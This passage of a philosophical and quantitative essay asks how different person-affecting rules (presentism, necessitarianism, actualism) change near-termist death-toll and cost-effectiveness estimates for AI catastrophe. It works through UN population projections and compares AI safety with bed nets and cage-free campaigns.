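- **Survival:** present people live out their lives, and 100 quadrillion later people have good lives.
- **Succession:** present people die in 2040, but the same 100 quadrillion later people somehow exist anyway, and each lives ten years longer than in Survival.

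Succession is better than Survival if ten extra years for each of 100 quadrillion people outweigh the early deaths of 8 billion. In that case, if Survival were better than Extinction, Succession would be too. But Succession is not better than Extinction, because it only adds happy people, so Survival is not better than Extinction either.

Chloe's supposedly neutral absence has cancelled out 8 billion deaths, even though the near-termist wanted to ignore her and count only the deaths. Broome describes a similar problem with global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. Warming will also change how many people are ever born, so if population changes are neutral in this way, warming is probably not bad overall. Broome thinks this is absurd, so he gives up the intuition of neutrality, although he shares it.

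One way out is to deny that benefits to later people could outweigh 8 billion deaths, however many of them benefit. Another is to say that adding people stops being neutral when their lives are good enough, but then a near-termist must admit that creating very happy people is an improvement. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is an acceptable feature of neutrality. He says the outcomes lack a ranking because different orders of preference are permissible. This may be coherent, but it doesn't support the claim that killing everyone is clearly worse than not doing so.

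Broome leaves open a different possibility, that the world would be better with Chloe in it but nobody has a responsibility to bring that about, just as a couple do nothing wrong by remaining childless. He suggests this might also apply to large public decisions. A near-termist could then accept that extinction would mean the loss of far more than 8 billion lives, while maintaining that governments are responsible only for the 8 billion.

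### Thornley's arguments and Gloor's reply

Thornley makes a broader case in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (2024), a forum post signed EJT. One argument, from his colleague Tomi Francis, concerns 100 people who already exist and ten billion who might come to exist.

| Option | 100 existing people | Ten billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 each | Do not exist |
| B | 41 each | 41 each |
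| C | 40 each | 100 each |

B seems better than A, because the existing people gain and the extra people have good lives. C seems better than B, because ten billion people gain a great deal and 100 people lose very little. So C is better than A, and the only difference is that C contains ten billion more happy people.

A person-affecting theorist can reply that B is better than A only when C is unavailable, and Meacham's formula gives this result. With all three options available, A and C each do 100 units of harm, while B does 590 billion, because each extra person has 59 less than they could have had. Thornley answers that this is harm only in a technical sense. Someone who gives a stranger £10, when they could have given £0 or £11, leaves the stranger with less than the stranger could have had, but hasn't harmed them in the ordinary sense. The extra people in B are as well off as everyone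 else, so it is hard to see why their existence should count against B.

Another of Francis's arguments is more favorable to near-termists. Suppose Adam has a welfare of 99 and we create Eve with 100. This is as good as Adam having 100 and Eve 99. That, however, is better than Adam having 99 and a different person, Steve, having 1. So creating Eve with 100 is better than creating Steve with 1, although it isn't better for either of them. By the same reasoning, it is better for Beth to live to 80 than for Ben to die at nine. But a near-termist who accepts this needs another reason to leave Chloe out, just as a wide necessitarian does.

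Like Broome, Thornley considers retreating from claims about value to claims about what people may do. He again argues against both narrow views, which permit creating Amy with a well-being of 1 instead of Bobby with 100, and wide views, which don't.

To argue against narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both Amy and Bobby with welfare 10 each. On the simple harm theory, creating Amy alone then does 9 units of harm and creating both does 90, so only creating Bobby alone is permissible. Adding an option that is itself wrong has made creating Amy alone wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, heard that there was also cherry, and said that in that case he would have the blueberry. This objection seems weaker to me than the others, because the new option gives Amy a complaint if she is created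 alone, whereas the availability of cherry pie gives no new reason against ordering apple.

Thornley argues against wide views by splitting the decision into two. We first choose whether to create Amy and later whether to create Bobby. On a person-affecting view, it should be permissible to create Amy and permissible not to create Bobby, but together these choices have the result that wide views forbid in a single choice. If we forbid the combination, then whether a friend may decline to have a child depends on how happy her earlier children are. A theory whose verdicts depend on how we divide up a series of decisions would also be hard to apply to AI policy.

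In the comments, Lukas Gloor replied that a theory need not rank what is best for existing people and what is best for possible people on a single scale. Gloor compared a person-affecting altruist to a utilitarian parent who mainly wants to help humanity but would not neglect her own children. The altruist cares mainly about people who exist or are sure to exist. She follows only a minimal standard, "don't be a jerk", towards people whose existence depends on her choices. This standard rules out acts that are objectionable on every plausible view of those people's interests.

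Thornley pointed out that the post already considers giving up claims about value, and that the arguments about Amy and Bobby apply to what remains. Gloor accepted that those arguments still needed some answer. Even so, this view is probably the most accurate description of what near-termists believe. Few of them try to rank every possible population, and it is reasonable to help one group without a complete theory of what we owe to another.

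But Gloor's altruist cares fully only about people who are sure to exist, and if AI policy changes who is born, Ben isn't one of them. She applies only the minimal standard to him, which would presumably forbid letting a nine-year-old die when preventing it is easy, but gives no number to put in a death toll. To count Ben's 71 years in full, she has to care about whoever is born in 2031, as Heyd does when he counts places.

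### Better lives instead of more lives

If future people matter only on condition that they exist, preventing extinction does not benefit those who would otherwise never be born, but improving the lives of people who will be born still counts as a benefit.

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, points out that many asymmetric views still demand sacrifices from the present generation to improve future lives, even though they include no duty to create happy people. He sketches one such view for choices between two options. We add up three things:

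1. the difference in total well-being for people who exist under both options;
2. the difference for people who exist under only one option, comparing equal numbers on each side;
3. if one option has extra people left over and their lives are bad, the badness of those lives.

Extra people with good lives add nothing. When the outcome is uncertain, we use expected numbers and expected totals instead.

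Suppose the risk of extinction is 5%, and 100 quadrillion people will live later if humanity survives. A safety measure that lowers the risk to 4%, with no effect on how well later people live, is worth 1% of 247 billion life-years, or about 2.5 billion. A policy that leaves the risk at 5% but gives each later person the equivalent of one extra second of life is worth more, because it benefits an expected 95 quadrillion people.

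This is a serious problem for a near-termist. She adopted a conditional view to keep the far future out of the sum, but the view gives her a reason to improve later lives. She can ignore benefits after the next few decades, but the view doesn't justify this, since Chloe's interests count fully if Chloe exists.

The result depends on comparing different people across options, as Thomas's second step does. On a narrower view, replacing people who have good lives with different people who have better ones is no improvement. Even on this view, Thomas argues, replacing lives that are bad overall with good ones can justify some loss to present people, because the people with bad lives would have had a complaint. He concludes that a great many views support work to make bad future lives fewer and less severe.

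*Paper summary*, a digest of Greaves and MacAskill's case for strong longtermism, similarly argues that even if preventing extinction has little long-term value, people can reduce the chance of a future with many bad lives by influencing which values a superintelligent AI has.

Much AI safety work would help with both aims, since an AI system that people can't control might kill everyone or treat the survivors cruelly. But some projects serve only one. A bunker that lets 1,000 people survive and repopulate the Earth could be enormously valuable on the total view. On Thomas's view, its value is that of the 1,000 lives it saves, and it would be better not to build it if their descendants would mostly be miserable.

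## How far the death tolls differ, by date and by severity

The rules disagree about whose lives a safety measure saves, but how much this changes the numbers depends on when the catastrophe happens and whom it kills. We can calculate the difference with one formula:

expected counted deaths = sum over years of (probability of a catastrophe in that year) × (share of people it kills) × (counted people alive in that year)

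For human extinction, the share killed is 1. To get life-years instead of deaths, we multiply each year's figure by the average number of years the victims would otherwise have lived.

People who hold different rules can agree on the probability and the share killed, because these are empirical estimates. The rule affects only the last factor. For a catastrophe in 2050, the gap between a headcount and the count of a presentist deciding in 2026 is the number of interval births who are still living in 2050. (This assumes that the catastrophe kills the same share of every age group, which is automatically true of extinction but not of smaller disasters.)

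### Interval births in 2029, 2050 and 2100

The UN Population Division's newest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), show the world's population growing from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reproduces the UN's total for each year, including 8.34 billion for the end of 2026, which we can take as the date of the decision.

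The totals don't separate interval births from everyone else, but we can identify them by age, since anyone younger than 23 and a half in the middle of 2050 will have been born after 2026. *How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu 2024) gives the UN's figures for 2050 as 2.61 billion people under 20 and 3.25 billion under 25. Interpolating between them gives 3.06 billion interval births.

The estimate for 2100 is rougher. People alive today will be at least 73 by then. Pew Research Center projects 2.4 billion people aged 65 or over in 2100, and IPS's *The Profound Rise of the Elderly* (2025) projects that 9.3% of the population, or about 0.95 billion people, will be 80 or over. So around 1.5 billion people should be old enough to have been alive in 2026.

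| Date of extinction | Everyone alive (headcount) | Already alive at the end of 2026 (presentism) | Interval births | Their share of deaths | Their share of life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 8.54 billion | 8.15 billion | 0.39 billion | 5% | 8% |
| Mid-2050 | 9.66 billion | 6.60 billion | 3.06 billion | 32% | 50% |
| Mid-2100 | 10.18 billion | 1.5 billion | 8.7 billion | 85% | 97% |

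The last column uses figures from GeoRank, a statistics site, for how much longer people of each age would live at 2026 death rates.

The first date matches a recent warning from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (Forbes Australia, November 2026). He did not say how many people a takeover would kill, so his warning can be used for the date in the formula but not for the share killed. If a takeover killed everyone at the end of 2029, presentists would count 95% of the deaths that a headcount includes, and necessitarians would count between 95% and 100%. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe can differ twentyfold, so someone who expects the danger this soon can mostly ignore the choice between these rules when estimating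 the toll.

That is no longer true by 2050. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047. These are dates for a level of ability, and a catastrophe could come earlier, later or never. But someone who accepts these dates and thinks the main danger will arrive with AI this capable should use something like the middle row of the table.

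In that row, interval births account for a third of the deaths but half of the life-years lost, because they are all under 24 and would have about 65 years left on average, compared with about 30 for everyone else. The choice of rule therefore makes more difference when a near-termist counts life-years instead of deaths.

A necessitarian's count for 2050 depends on how quickly a decision made now changes who is born. If it affects all conceptions within a year, only about 160 million of the people born between now and 2050 and still alive then would have existed anyway, and she counts 6.8 billion people. If that takes ten years, she counts about 7.3 billion. Both figures are closer to the presentist's count than to the total population.

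Presentism can also reverse the ranking of two risks that fall at different dates. Suppose one project would remove a 10% risk of extinction at the end of 2029 and another would remove a 10% risk in 2100. Counting everyone alive at the time, the second project saves more people in expectation, about 1.02 billion compared with 854 million. For a presentist, the first saves 815 million and the second only 150 million.

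Birth rates may fall faster than the UN expects. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paper in which the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague project that the population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056. The UN projects 9.88 billion for that year. If the whole difference came from fewer births after 2026, surviving interval births in 2056 would number about 2.9 billion instead of 3.8 billion. They would still make up about a third of humanity. The presentist's count would not change, because everyone she counts has already been born.

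### Spreading the risk over the century

Forecasters often estimate the risk for a whole century instead of a single year. Lewis, for example, starts from a 1% risk of extinction over the century and spreads it evenly, at 0.01% a year. Multiplying the 1% by today's population of 8.34 billion gives 83 million expected deaths, but this ignores how the population will change over the century.

A presentist counts only people alive today, and fewer of them are left each year, so she has to multiply each year's risk by the number still alive.

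We can estimate the difference by applying the survival rates in GeoRank's table to the number of people in each age group, taken from Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). If the 1% risk is spread evenly from 2027 to 2100 and death rates stay at 2026 levels, an average of about 4.9 billion of the people now living would be alive over that period, so the expected toll is 49 million. Death rates will probably fall, which raises the average to roughly 5.2 billion and the toll to 52 million. The figure of 83 million is therefore too high for a presentist, at about 1.6 to 1.7 times these tolls.

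The error is larger for life-years. People now alive have about 372 billion years of life left, an average of 45 each. (Lewis's figure of 247 billion is lower partly because he subtracts people's average age from life expectancy at birth. Someone who has already reached 40 can expect to live to almost 79, five years longer than a newborn can at the same death rates.) A 1% risk of losing all 372 billion years tomorrow is an expected loss of 3.7 billion years. If the same risk is spread over the rest of the century, the expected loss for a presentist is only about 1.4 billion, so multiplying today's total by 1% gives a figure about 2.6 times too high.

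The factor is larger because the people who remain are older as well as fewer. At 2026 death rates, about 3.8 billion of the people alive today would still be alive in 2075, with an average of 18 years left to live. If extinction happened that year, they would lose 68 billion life-years, less than a fifth of what today's population would lose if it happened now.

If the risk is spread over the century, using today's population overstates the expected deaths for presentists but understates them for someone who counts everyone alive when the catastrophe happens. The UN's projections imply an average population of about 9.8 billion between 2027 and 2100, so by the second count a 1% risk means 98 million expected deaths, rather than the 83 million calculated from today's population.

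If everyone who would die is counted, extinction at any date between now and 2100 would take about 370 to 400 billion life-years, assuming 2026 death rates. Lewis expected an ageing population to make preventing later extinction somewhat less valuable, even on this way of counting. The average number of years left does fall, from about 45 per person now to 37 in 2100, but the population grows by more than a fifth, which keeps the total nearly constant. Longer lives would raise the total, and the UN expects life expectancy at birth to rise from 73.3 in 2024 to 77.4 by 2054.

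These factors assume that the risk is spread evenly over time. If all of it fell before the end of 2029, multiplying by today's population would overstate the deaths a presentist counts by only about 1% and the life-years lost by about 3%. If most of it came after 2050, the overstatement would be much larger than under an even spread. A near-termist who gives a single figure for the century's risk therefore leaves out its timing, which a presentist needs to estimate the toll.

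### A catastrophe that kills one person in ten

AI could also cause a partial catastrophe that kills many people but leaves survivors who go on having children. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and is ten times as likely as extinction adds as much to the expected death toll as extinction does. Some safety measures would reduce both risks, so smaller disasters could account for a large part of a near-termist's case for them.

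Suppose a catastrophe in mid-2050 kills one person in ten at every age, or 966 million people. A presentist counts 660 million of these deaths, and a necessitarian counts between about 676 and 732 million, depending on how quickly the decision changed who was born. If the decision did not change who was born, both necessitarians and actualists count all 966 million.

The figures so far are just those for extinction divided by ten. The proportions change when the victims' ages change. Famine might mainly kill small children, war young adults, and disease the old. The table below keeps the number of deaths at 966 million and changes only who dies.

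| Victims in 2050 | Deaths a presentist counts | Life-years lost, headcount | Life-years lost, presentism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people over 25 | 966 million | 29 billion | 29 billion |
| The same share of every age group | 660 million | 40 billion | 20 billion |
| Twice the risk for those born after 2026 | 500 million | 45 billion | 15 billion |
| Only people under 20 | 0 | 64 billion | 0 |

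Measured by total life-years lost, the four catastrophes get worse from the top row to the bottom, because younger victims lose more years. A presentist ranks them in the reverse order. In 2026, she would rather face a catastrophe that killed 966 million children and teenagers in 2050 than one that killed the same number of adults that year.

This can't happen with extinction on a given date, because everyone dies. The victims have the same ages as the population, so the presentist's figure is always the same fraction of the headcount. She can underestimate how bad extinction would be, but she would not prefer an extinction that killed the young, since they die in every extinction.

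A presentist can reply that most of the victims in the last row would have parents or grandparents who were alive in 2026, and that the grief of these relatives counts. This reply is stronger here than in the case of extinction, because many of the relatives would survive to grieve. Losing a child is one of the worst things that can happen to a parent, so counting this grief would probably be enough to reverse the ranking in the table, though it would still give no weight to what the children lose.

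The age of the victims matters for policy because a government may have to choose which kind of disaster to prepare for. Suppose it can pay for either a vaccine programme that protects old people from an engineered disease or food stores that protect young children from famine. If either option would save the same number of people in 2050, a presentist deciding in 2026 would choose the vaccines, while someone counting life-years as of 2050 would choose the food stores.

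### Dev, who is born into the damage

Partial catastrophes also have victims who are not yet alive when they happen. Suppose a disaster in 2050 kills a tenth of humanity and contaminates a large region's water supply. Two people meet in a camp for survivors and have a son, Dev, in 2053. He dies at eight because the water is still poisonous. His parents would never have met without the catastrophe.

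A presentist in 2026 does not count Dev because he isn't alive. A necessitarian comparing prevention with doing nothing does not count him because he exists only if the catastrophe happens. He is also missing from the 2050 headcount of the dead because he is conceived two years later. But if the catastrophe happens, Dev is an actual person, so an actualist counts him.

There could be many children like him. Liu's figures imply roughly 130 million births a year around 2050. If births fell in proportion to the population, there would be about 117 million a year after the catastrophe, or 2.3 billion over the next 20 years. If the damage killed one in ten of these children while they were young, about 234 million would die, almost a quarter of the number who died in 2050. Because even small disruptions change which children are conceived, nearly all of them would not have existed without the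 disaster.

An actualist should not simply add 234 million to her death toll, because Dev's death, like Ben's when the alternative is a pause in 2026, is no reason to prefer an outcome in which he would never have lived. His life adds to the case for prevention only if it is bad overall.

Dev's death does matter to an actualist when she compares outcomes in which he exists. Suppose that in 2026 a government can buy a store of water filters, to be used only after a catastrophe, and assume that buying them has no effect on who is born. If the catastrophe happens, Dev dies at eight without the filters and lives to 80 with them, so an actualist counts the 72 years he would gain.

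A necessitarian's answer depends on what else the government could do. If it can't prevent the catastrophe and can only decide whether to buy the filters, Dev exists either way, so she counts his 72 years. If it can also prevent the catastrophe, Dev wouldn't exist under that option, so she stops counting him, even when comparing the outcomes with and without filters. As with the ban on AI, adding a better policy to the options can therefore weaken the case for a useful precaution.

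A presentist deciding in 2026 gives the filters no value for Dev's sake, whatever the other options are. She would count him if she decided in 2055, when he is two, but by then the factories that could have made the filters might no longer exist.

A near-termist who wants to count Dev would most naturally count his place, as a wide necessitarian counts Ben's. We can then compare Dev with Dora, a child who would have been born in the undamaged world and lived to 80, a difference of 72 years. This seems to fit what most people would say about a disaster that left the next generation with poisoned water, that it was worse because children later died from it.

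But if we count places, a partial catastrophe whose damage lasts long enough can come out worse than extinction, which is an unwelcome result. On this approach, about 399 billion life-years are lost if extinction happens in 2050. People who would have been born later add nothing to that total, because their places exist only if humanity survives. The partial catastrophe starts with a loss of 40 billion life-years, but children born later have counterparts in the undamaged world, so their losses keep adding to the total.

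If the damage permanently shortened lives by ten years, life expectancy would fall from the 77.4 that the UN expects in 2054 to the world average of 2003. With 117 million births a year, each year's births would add 1.17 billion lost life-years. After a little over 300 years, the partial catastrophe would count as worse than extinction, even though 90% of people survived it and their descendants had lives worth living.

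Such lasting damage is far from certain. According to GeoRank, China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 15 and 30 million people, and world life expectancy fell from 51.6 years in 1958 to 47.8 in 1960, then rose to 53.2 by 1962. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it recovered from a low of 70.9 in 2021 to 72.6 in 2022. Both disasters killed far less than a tenth of humanity, so they are weak evidence about the aftermath of a much larger catastrophe, especially if AI systems remained dangerous afterwards.

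A near-termist can avoid the 300-year result by counting only losses in the coming decades. If the damage takes ten years from each life, 20 years of births add about 23 billion lost life-years to the original 40 billion. The partial catastrophe is then still much less bad than extinction. But as with Thomas's view, the rule itself does not justify the cut-off.

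## Which people published near-termist estimates count

Near-termists have to use a population that fits their chosen rule, but published estimates don't always do this. For example, an author may say that only people alive today matter and then multiply a risk lasting until 2100 by the whole of today's population.

We can find such mismatches by checking an author's statement of who counts against the population in the calculation and the period the risk covers.

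### Estimates over short periods

Lewis's 2018 numbers are old, but he was unusually clear about whom he was counting. He imagines a project that costs $1 billion a year and lowers that year's risk of extinction by 1%, from 0.0001 to 0.000099. In his model, a year of spending saves about 330,000 life-years in expectation, out of the 247 billion that 7.6 billion people had left to live. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year. The mean in his simulation is higher, at $9,200 (range $1,500 to $26,000), presumably because the runs in which the money achieves little raise the average. He concludes that the project is a worse buy than the best global health charities but a better one than extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

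Hardly any of this depends on who counts. A year's births are fewer than 2% of the people alive, and on average only half of them would have happened before a catastrophe at a random date in the year. Lewis's shortcut for life expectancy matters more. Replacing it with a life table and using today's larger population raises the years of life at stake from 247 billion to 372 billion, which lowers the cost of each by about a third.

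For the years after the first, Lewis distinguishes a view that counts people who exist now from one that counts people who will "necessarily exist (however cashed out)". He thinks the second view would count everyone killed by an extinction 100 years from now. He is right if we count places, but probably wrong on a narrow reading of necessitarianism.

*How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day*, a forum post, gives a rougher calculation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The author reasons that if AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, delaying it by a day is worth 10% of 10 billion life-days. At about $0.50 per day of life saved, a figure the author derives from the charity evaluator GiveWell, the delay is worth $0.5 billion. The world has 8.3 billion people, so 10 billion is a fifth too high for a presentist, but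 the author wants only the right order of magnitude, so the excess doesn't matter.

### A century of risk and today's 8 billion

In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) tests the claim that existential risk would deserve priority even if future people had no moral value. He lists the cost of saving a life through various causes, counting "current lives only". For AI he uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk over the next century. He combines it with an older estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that an extra $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumes that the spending lasts 30 years and that "1%" means a hundredth of the risk, not a whole percentage point:

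($100 million × 30) ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375 per life

One commenter objected that estimates like these "overestimate the person-affecting value of existential risk reduction" because the group a presentist counts shrinks and ages over the century.

The commenter is right. Lifland says he is counting current lives, but he assumes 8 billion potential victims at every date, which is close to a headcount. If the risk is spread evenly, correcting for this raises the cost per life by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, from $375 to roughly $600 to $640. The factor for life-years is 2.6. The shift to a near-headcount doesn't help his argument, which is that someone who doesn't care about future people may lack a strong reason to put existential risk first. As the commenter pointed out, the correction makes that argument stronger.

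Lifland's estimates for other risks contain much larger uncertainties. For engineered pandemics, the paper he relies on implies a cost of $104,167 per life. Because the paper calls its estimate conservative, he lowers the figure to $1,000, the optimistic end of the range he considers. That adjustment is about 60 times as large as the correction for who counts.

His figure for existential risk in general, $125 to $1,250 per life, has a different problem. It comes from a proposal to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. A commenter argued that this is what donors might be willing to pay, apparently with future generations in mind, so it isn't evidence of how much risk their money would remove. Another commenter, who seems to have made the original proposal, replied that the figures could still be right for present lives. But he accepted a moderate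 penalty to cost-effectiveness, because some of the projects he favoured help civilisation recover rather than prevent the initial deaths.

Lifland added a note saying that if you divide the cost of a refuge by 8 billion, you credit present people with a benefit that mostly goes to people like Chloe.

Using today's population causes a smaller error over 30 years. A self-described near-termist, replying to Sanjay's *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?* (2023), thinks of extinction as mainly affecting people and animals "alive today" and puts its probability at 1 to 5% over 30 years. This person calculated that lowering that probability by one in a million would avert 8 billion × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths. If the risk is spread evenly, on average about 87% of the people now alive would still be living during those 30 years, so a presentist should count about 7,000. An error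 of one eighth would not have changed the writer's other reasons for not working on AI safety, which included a fear that technical safety research speeds AI up.

### Estimates that follow the same people

Jones avoids the problem by following one representative American through time. He sets the value of future generations to zero and argues that the risk to "people already alive" justifies heavy spending. In his model, people choose how much income to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after 10 years in the main case and after 5 to 20 years in others.

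Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times the average American's annual consumption. Allowing for the person being ten years older and discounting the future slightly lowers this to about 120 times. If the risk is 1% and spending could remove half of it, that reduction is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6, or 60% of one year's income. Jones then subtracts 20 percentage points because spending is only partly effective, which leaves 40% of GDP. His approximations are inaccurate for a share this large, and the exact solution is 15.8% of GDP a year. The average across his simulations is over 8%, and he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

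This estimate is presentist because it allows for the ageing of people alive today. If it counted whoever was alive when the risk arrived, newborn children would replace people who had died, so the average American would still be about 40 in ten years and the value of a life would stay at $10 million. For a risk that arrives in 20 years, a presentist who scales the value as Jones does would use only $5 million. Jones leaves out the few people who will die of other causes before the risk arrives, but this makes little difference over a decade.

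Shulman and Thornley value American lives over one decade and cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. A set of policies that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would therefore lower each American's risk of death by 0.055 points and save 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this is worth $646 billion, while the policies would cost less than $400 billion.

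The 330 million are today's Americans, but in this calculation the catastrophe comes at the end of the decade, when some of them will have died and children will have been born. Shulman and Thornley adjust for this, as their claim about the present generation requires. Using population projections, they calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025. Counting only those people reduces the benefit to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

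One of their supporting calculations lacks this check. In a footnote, they value a year of healthy life at $100,000 instead of using a value per life. They start from the 14.6 billion life-years that Americans would lose in a catastrophe in 2033, and arrive at $412 billion. That total appears to include children born after 2025. If 80% of it belongs to people alive in 2025, a presentist should count only about $330 billion, which is below the $400 billion ceiling on costs but slightly above the $320 billion total of the itemised costs. In this calculation, the choice of rule nearly decides whether the policies are worth funding. But Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate than 0.1, and with that figure the policies are easily worth funding under either rule.

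Shulman and Thornley's count is also narrower than presentism, since it includes only Americans, who are about 4% of the people now alive. Lifland, adapting an argument by Parfit, asks why someone who disregards future people should care equally about people who live far away. Shulman and Thornley don't have to answer this, because they are showing what the US government should fund on its usual criteria, and they treat the lives of foreigners as a further reason to act.

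The LessWrong post about dying young from AI covers even fewer people, only one British man aged 23. He combines official tables of death rates, a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe after it arrives, which he takes from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He calculates that by 2052 he has a 3.7% chance of dying from AI and a 5.3% chance of dying from natural causes, so AI makes up 41% of his total risk of death.

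A commenter found that he had allowed for survival when adding up natural deaths but not when adding up deaths from AI, so his AI total includes some deaths in years when the man would already be dead. Correcting this lowers the 41% only a little, because a man of 23 will probably live to 2052. The result is consistent with presentism, but we can't multiply it by 8 billion to get a death toll, because someone who is 75 today has little chance of being alive for a catastrophe in 2050.

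### Hens that have not hatched

Near-termists usually want to know whether AI safety is a better use of money than helping the poor or farmed animals. The comparison is fair only if the same rule about who counts applies to every cause.

The discussion below Plant's *Intuition Jousting* (2017) shows how easily an estimate can count a different group of people from the one in question. One commenter doubted that reducing catastrophic risks was the best use of money "if you are only considering the impact on beings alive today". Another replied with a calculation for AI that assumed a constant population of 8 billion. If there is a 10% risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and $1 billion of research would remove a hundredth of that risk, the research costs $125 per life saved. The Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, needed $3,000 to $7,000 or more per life. The second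 commenter wanted to help the present generation and also "those remaining to be born during my lifetime", and a constant population fits that group reasonably well.

The first commenter then said that campaigns against factory farming looked stronger if the aim was benefits over the next 50 years. According to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, corporate campaigns could spare 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, at one cent per year.

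Shulman pointed out that these campaigns "don't help any beings alive at the time". When a company changes its policy, farmers keep later flocks in barns rather than moving the hens already in cages, and those later flocks haven't hatched when the donor gives the money. Anyone who supports the campaigns has therefore already rejected strict presentism. The first commenter admitted to having switched "without noticing" from counting beings alive today to counting benefits over the next 50 years.

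This is the clearest case of an unannounced shift, because the person who made it admitted it. Another participant complained that people kept making the same mistake, citing the restriction of concern to living beings to defend projects that only a 50-year time limit could support. The restriction is a claim about which changes are good in principle, whereas the time limit is a practical limit on what to consider.

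The practical limit may not keep the numbers small either. Shulman imagined rapid AI progress beginning in 30 years and multiplying the population at least a thousandfold over the following decade, with most of the new individuals being AIs. In that case, nearly all the well-being of the next 50 years would belong to beings who do not exist yet. A near-termist who looks only 50 years ahead but counts everyone who lives in that time could end up with a total dominated by future beings, as a longtermist's is.

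Some of these rules can exclude the whole benefit of a campaign for hens. A commenter on Lifland's post noted that farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, so few if any of the animals a campaign will help are alive when it starts, and a presentist leaves out the rest. A narrow necessitarian would probably leave them out too, because the reform changes which chicks hatch. If a campaign instead reduces the number of animals farmed, its beneficiaries are animals who never exist, and a presentist gives that no value.

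The same point weakens an objection to AI safety. Another commenter argued that preventing extinction is much less attractive to a near-termist because extinction would also end the suffering of billions of factory-farmed animals. But if extinction happens in 2040, none of the chickens it would spare from suffering have been born yet. A near-termist who leaves Ben out because he isn't alive yet has no grounds for counting them.

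Bed nets fare better, since many of the children they protect are already alive. A commenter on Lifland's post thought that a presentist would miss only very young children, because donations pay for nets within a year or two, and that this wouldn't make much difference. The difference may be larger than that, because malaria mostly kills very young children. Suppose that the nets go up a year after the donation and last for two years, and that the deaths they prevent fall evenly over the first five years of life. The average death prevented then comes two years after the donation, when two fifths of children under five were not yet born at the time of the gift. A presentist would count only 60% of the lives saved, which raises Lifland's figure of $4,500 per life to $7,500. (Nets also prevent some deaths among older people and spare parents grief, so the true correction is probably smaller.)

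The table compares the causes under both rules, assuming that a child saved from malaria gains 60 years. It uses Lifland's figures for AI and for hens, whose benefits he converts into equivalent human lives at $450 each.

| Cost per life-year, or the equivalent for hens | Counting everyone alive at the time | Counting only those alive when the spending starts |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, on Lifland's assumptions | $8 | $21 |
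| AI safety, if money achieves a tenth as much | $80 | $210 |
| Bed nets | $75 | $125 |
| Cage-free campaigns | $7.50 | No benefit |

Correcting only the AI figure would cut AI safety's cost advantage over bed nets from about nine times to less than four. If we correct both figures, AI safety is about six times cheaper. The commenter who objected to Lifland's population figure was right about AI, but applying the objection only to AI makes bed nets look better than they should under presentism.

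The second row reflects a commenter's view that extra donations might achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars spent on existential risk, because donors fund the best projects first. If money for AI safety achieves a tenth as much as Lifland assumed, the two causes are almost equal when we count everyone, but bed nets are clearly better for a presentist, so in this case the rule affects where a donor should give.

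The figure for hens is the least certain in the table. Lifland calls it especially rough, and one commenter, who gives a chicken twice the moral weight of a human, estimates that the campaigns are 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's recommendations. Under strict presentism the campaigns have no value, so a higher multiplier would not change the result.

Every figure for saving human lives also assumes that death is bad for people because they lose years of life. Commenters on Plant's post discussed combining presentism with Epicurus's view that death is not bad for the person who dies. Someone who accepted both would see little value in preventing either malaria deaths or a painless extinction, and would instead spend the money on relieving present suffering, such as chronic pain or mental illness.

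Donors should compare these costs with the price of saving a life through charity, not with the value of life that governments use. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a 2025 forum summary of Jones's paper, compared Jones's $10 million per life with the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life through a GiveWell charity. The $10 million is the most that a policymaker would pay to save an American, while the $5,000 is a price at which donors can save someone today. Shulman and Thornley's policies easily pass the government's test. But Shulman and Thornley's figures imply a cost of about $80,000 for each life saved worldwide if the policies lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or $16,000 if they lower it by 0.5. Both are well above the price of saving a child with a bed net, under either rule.

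### Estimates without a definite population

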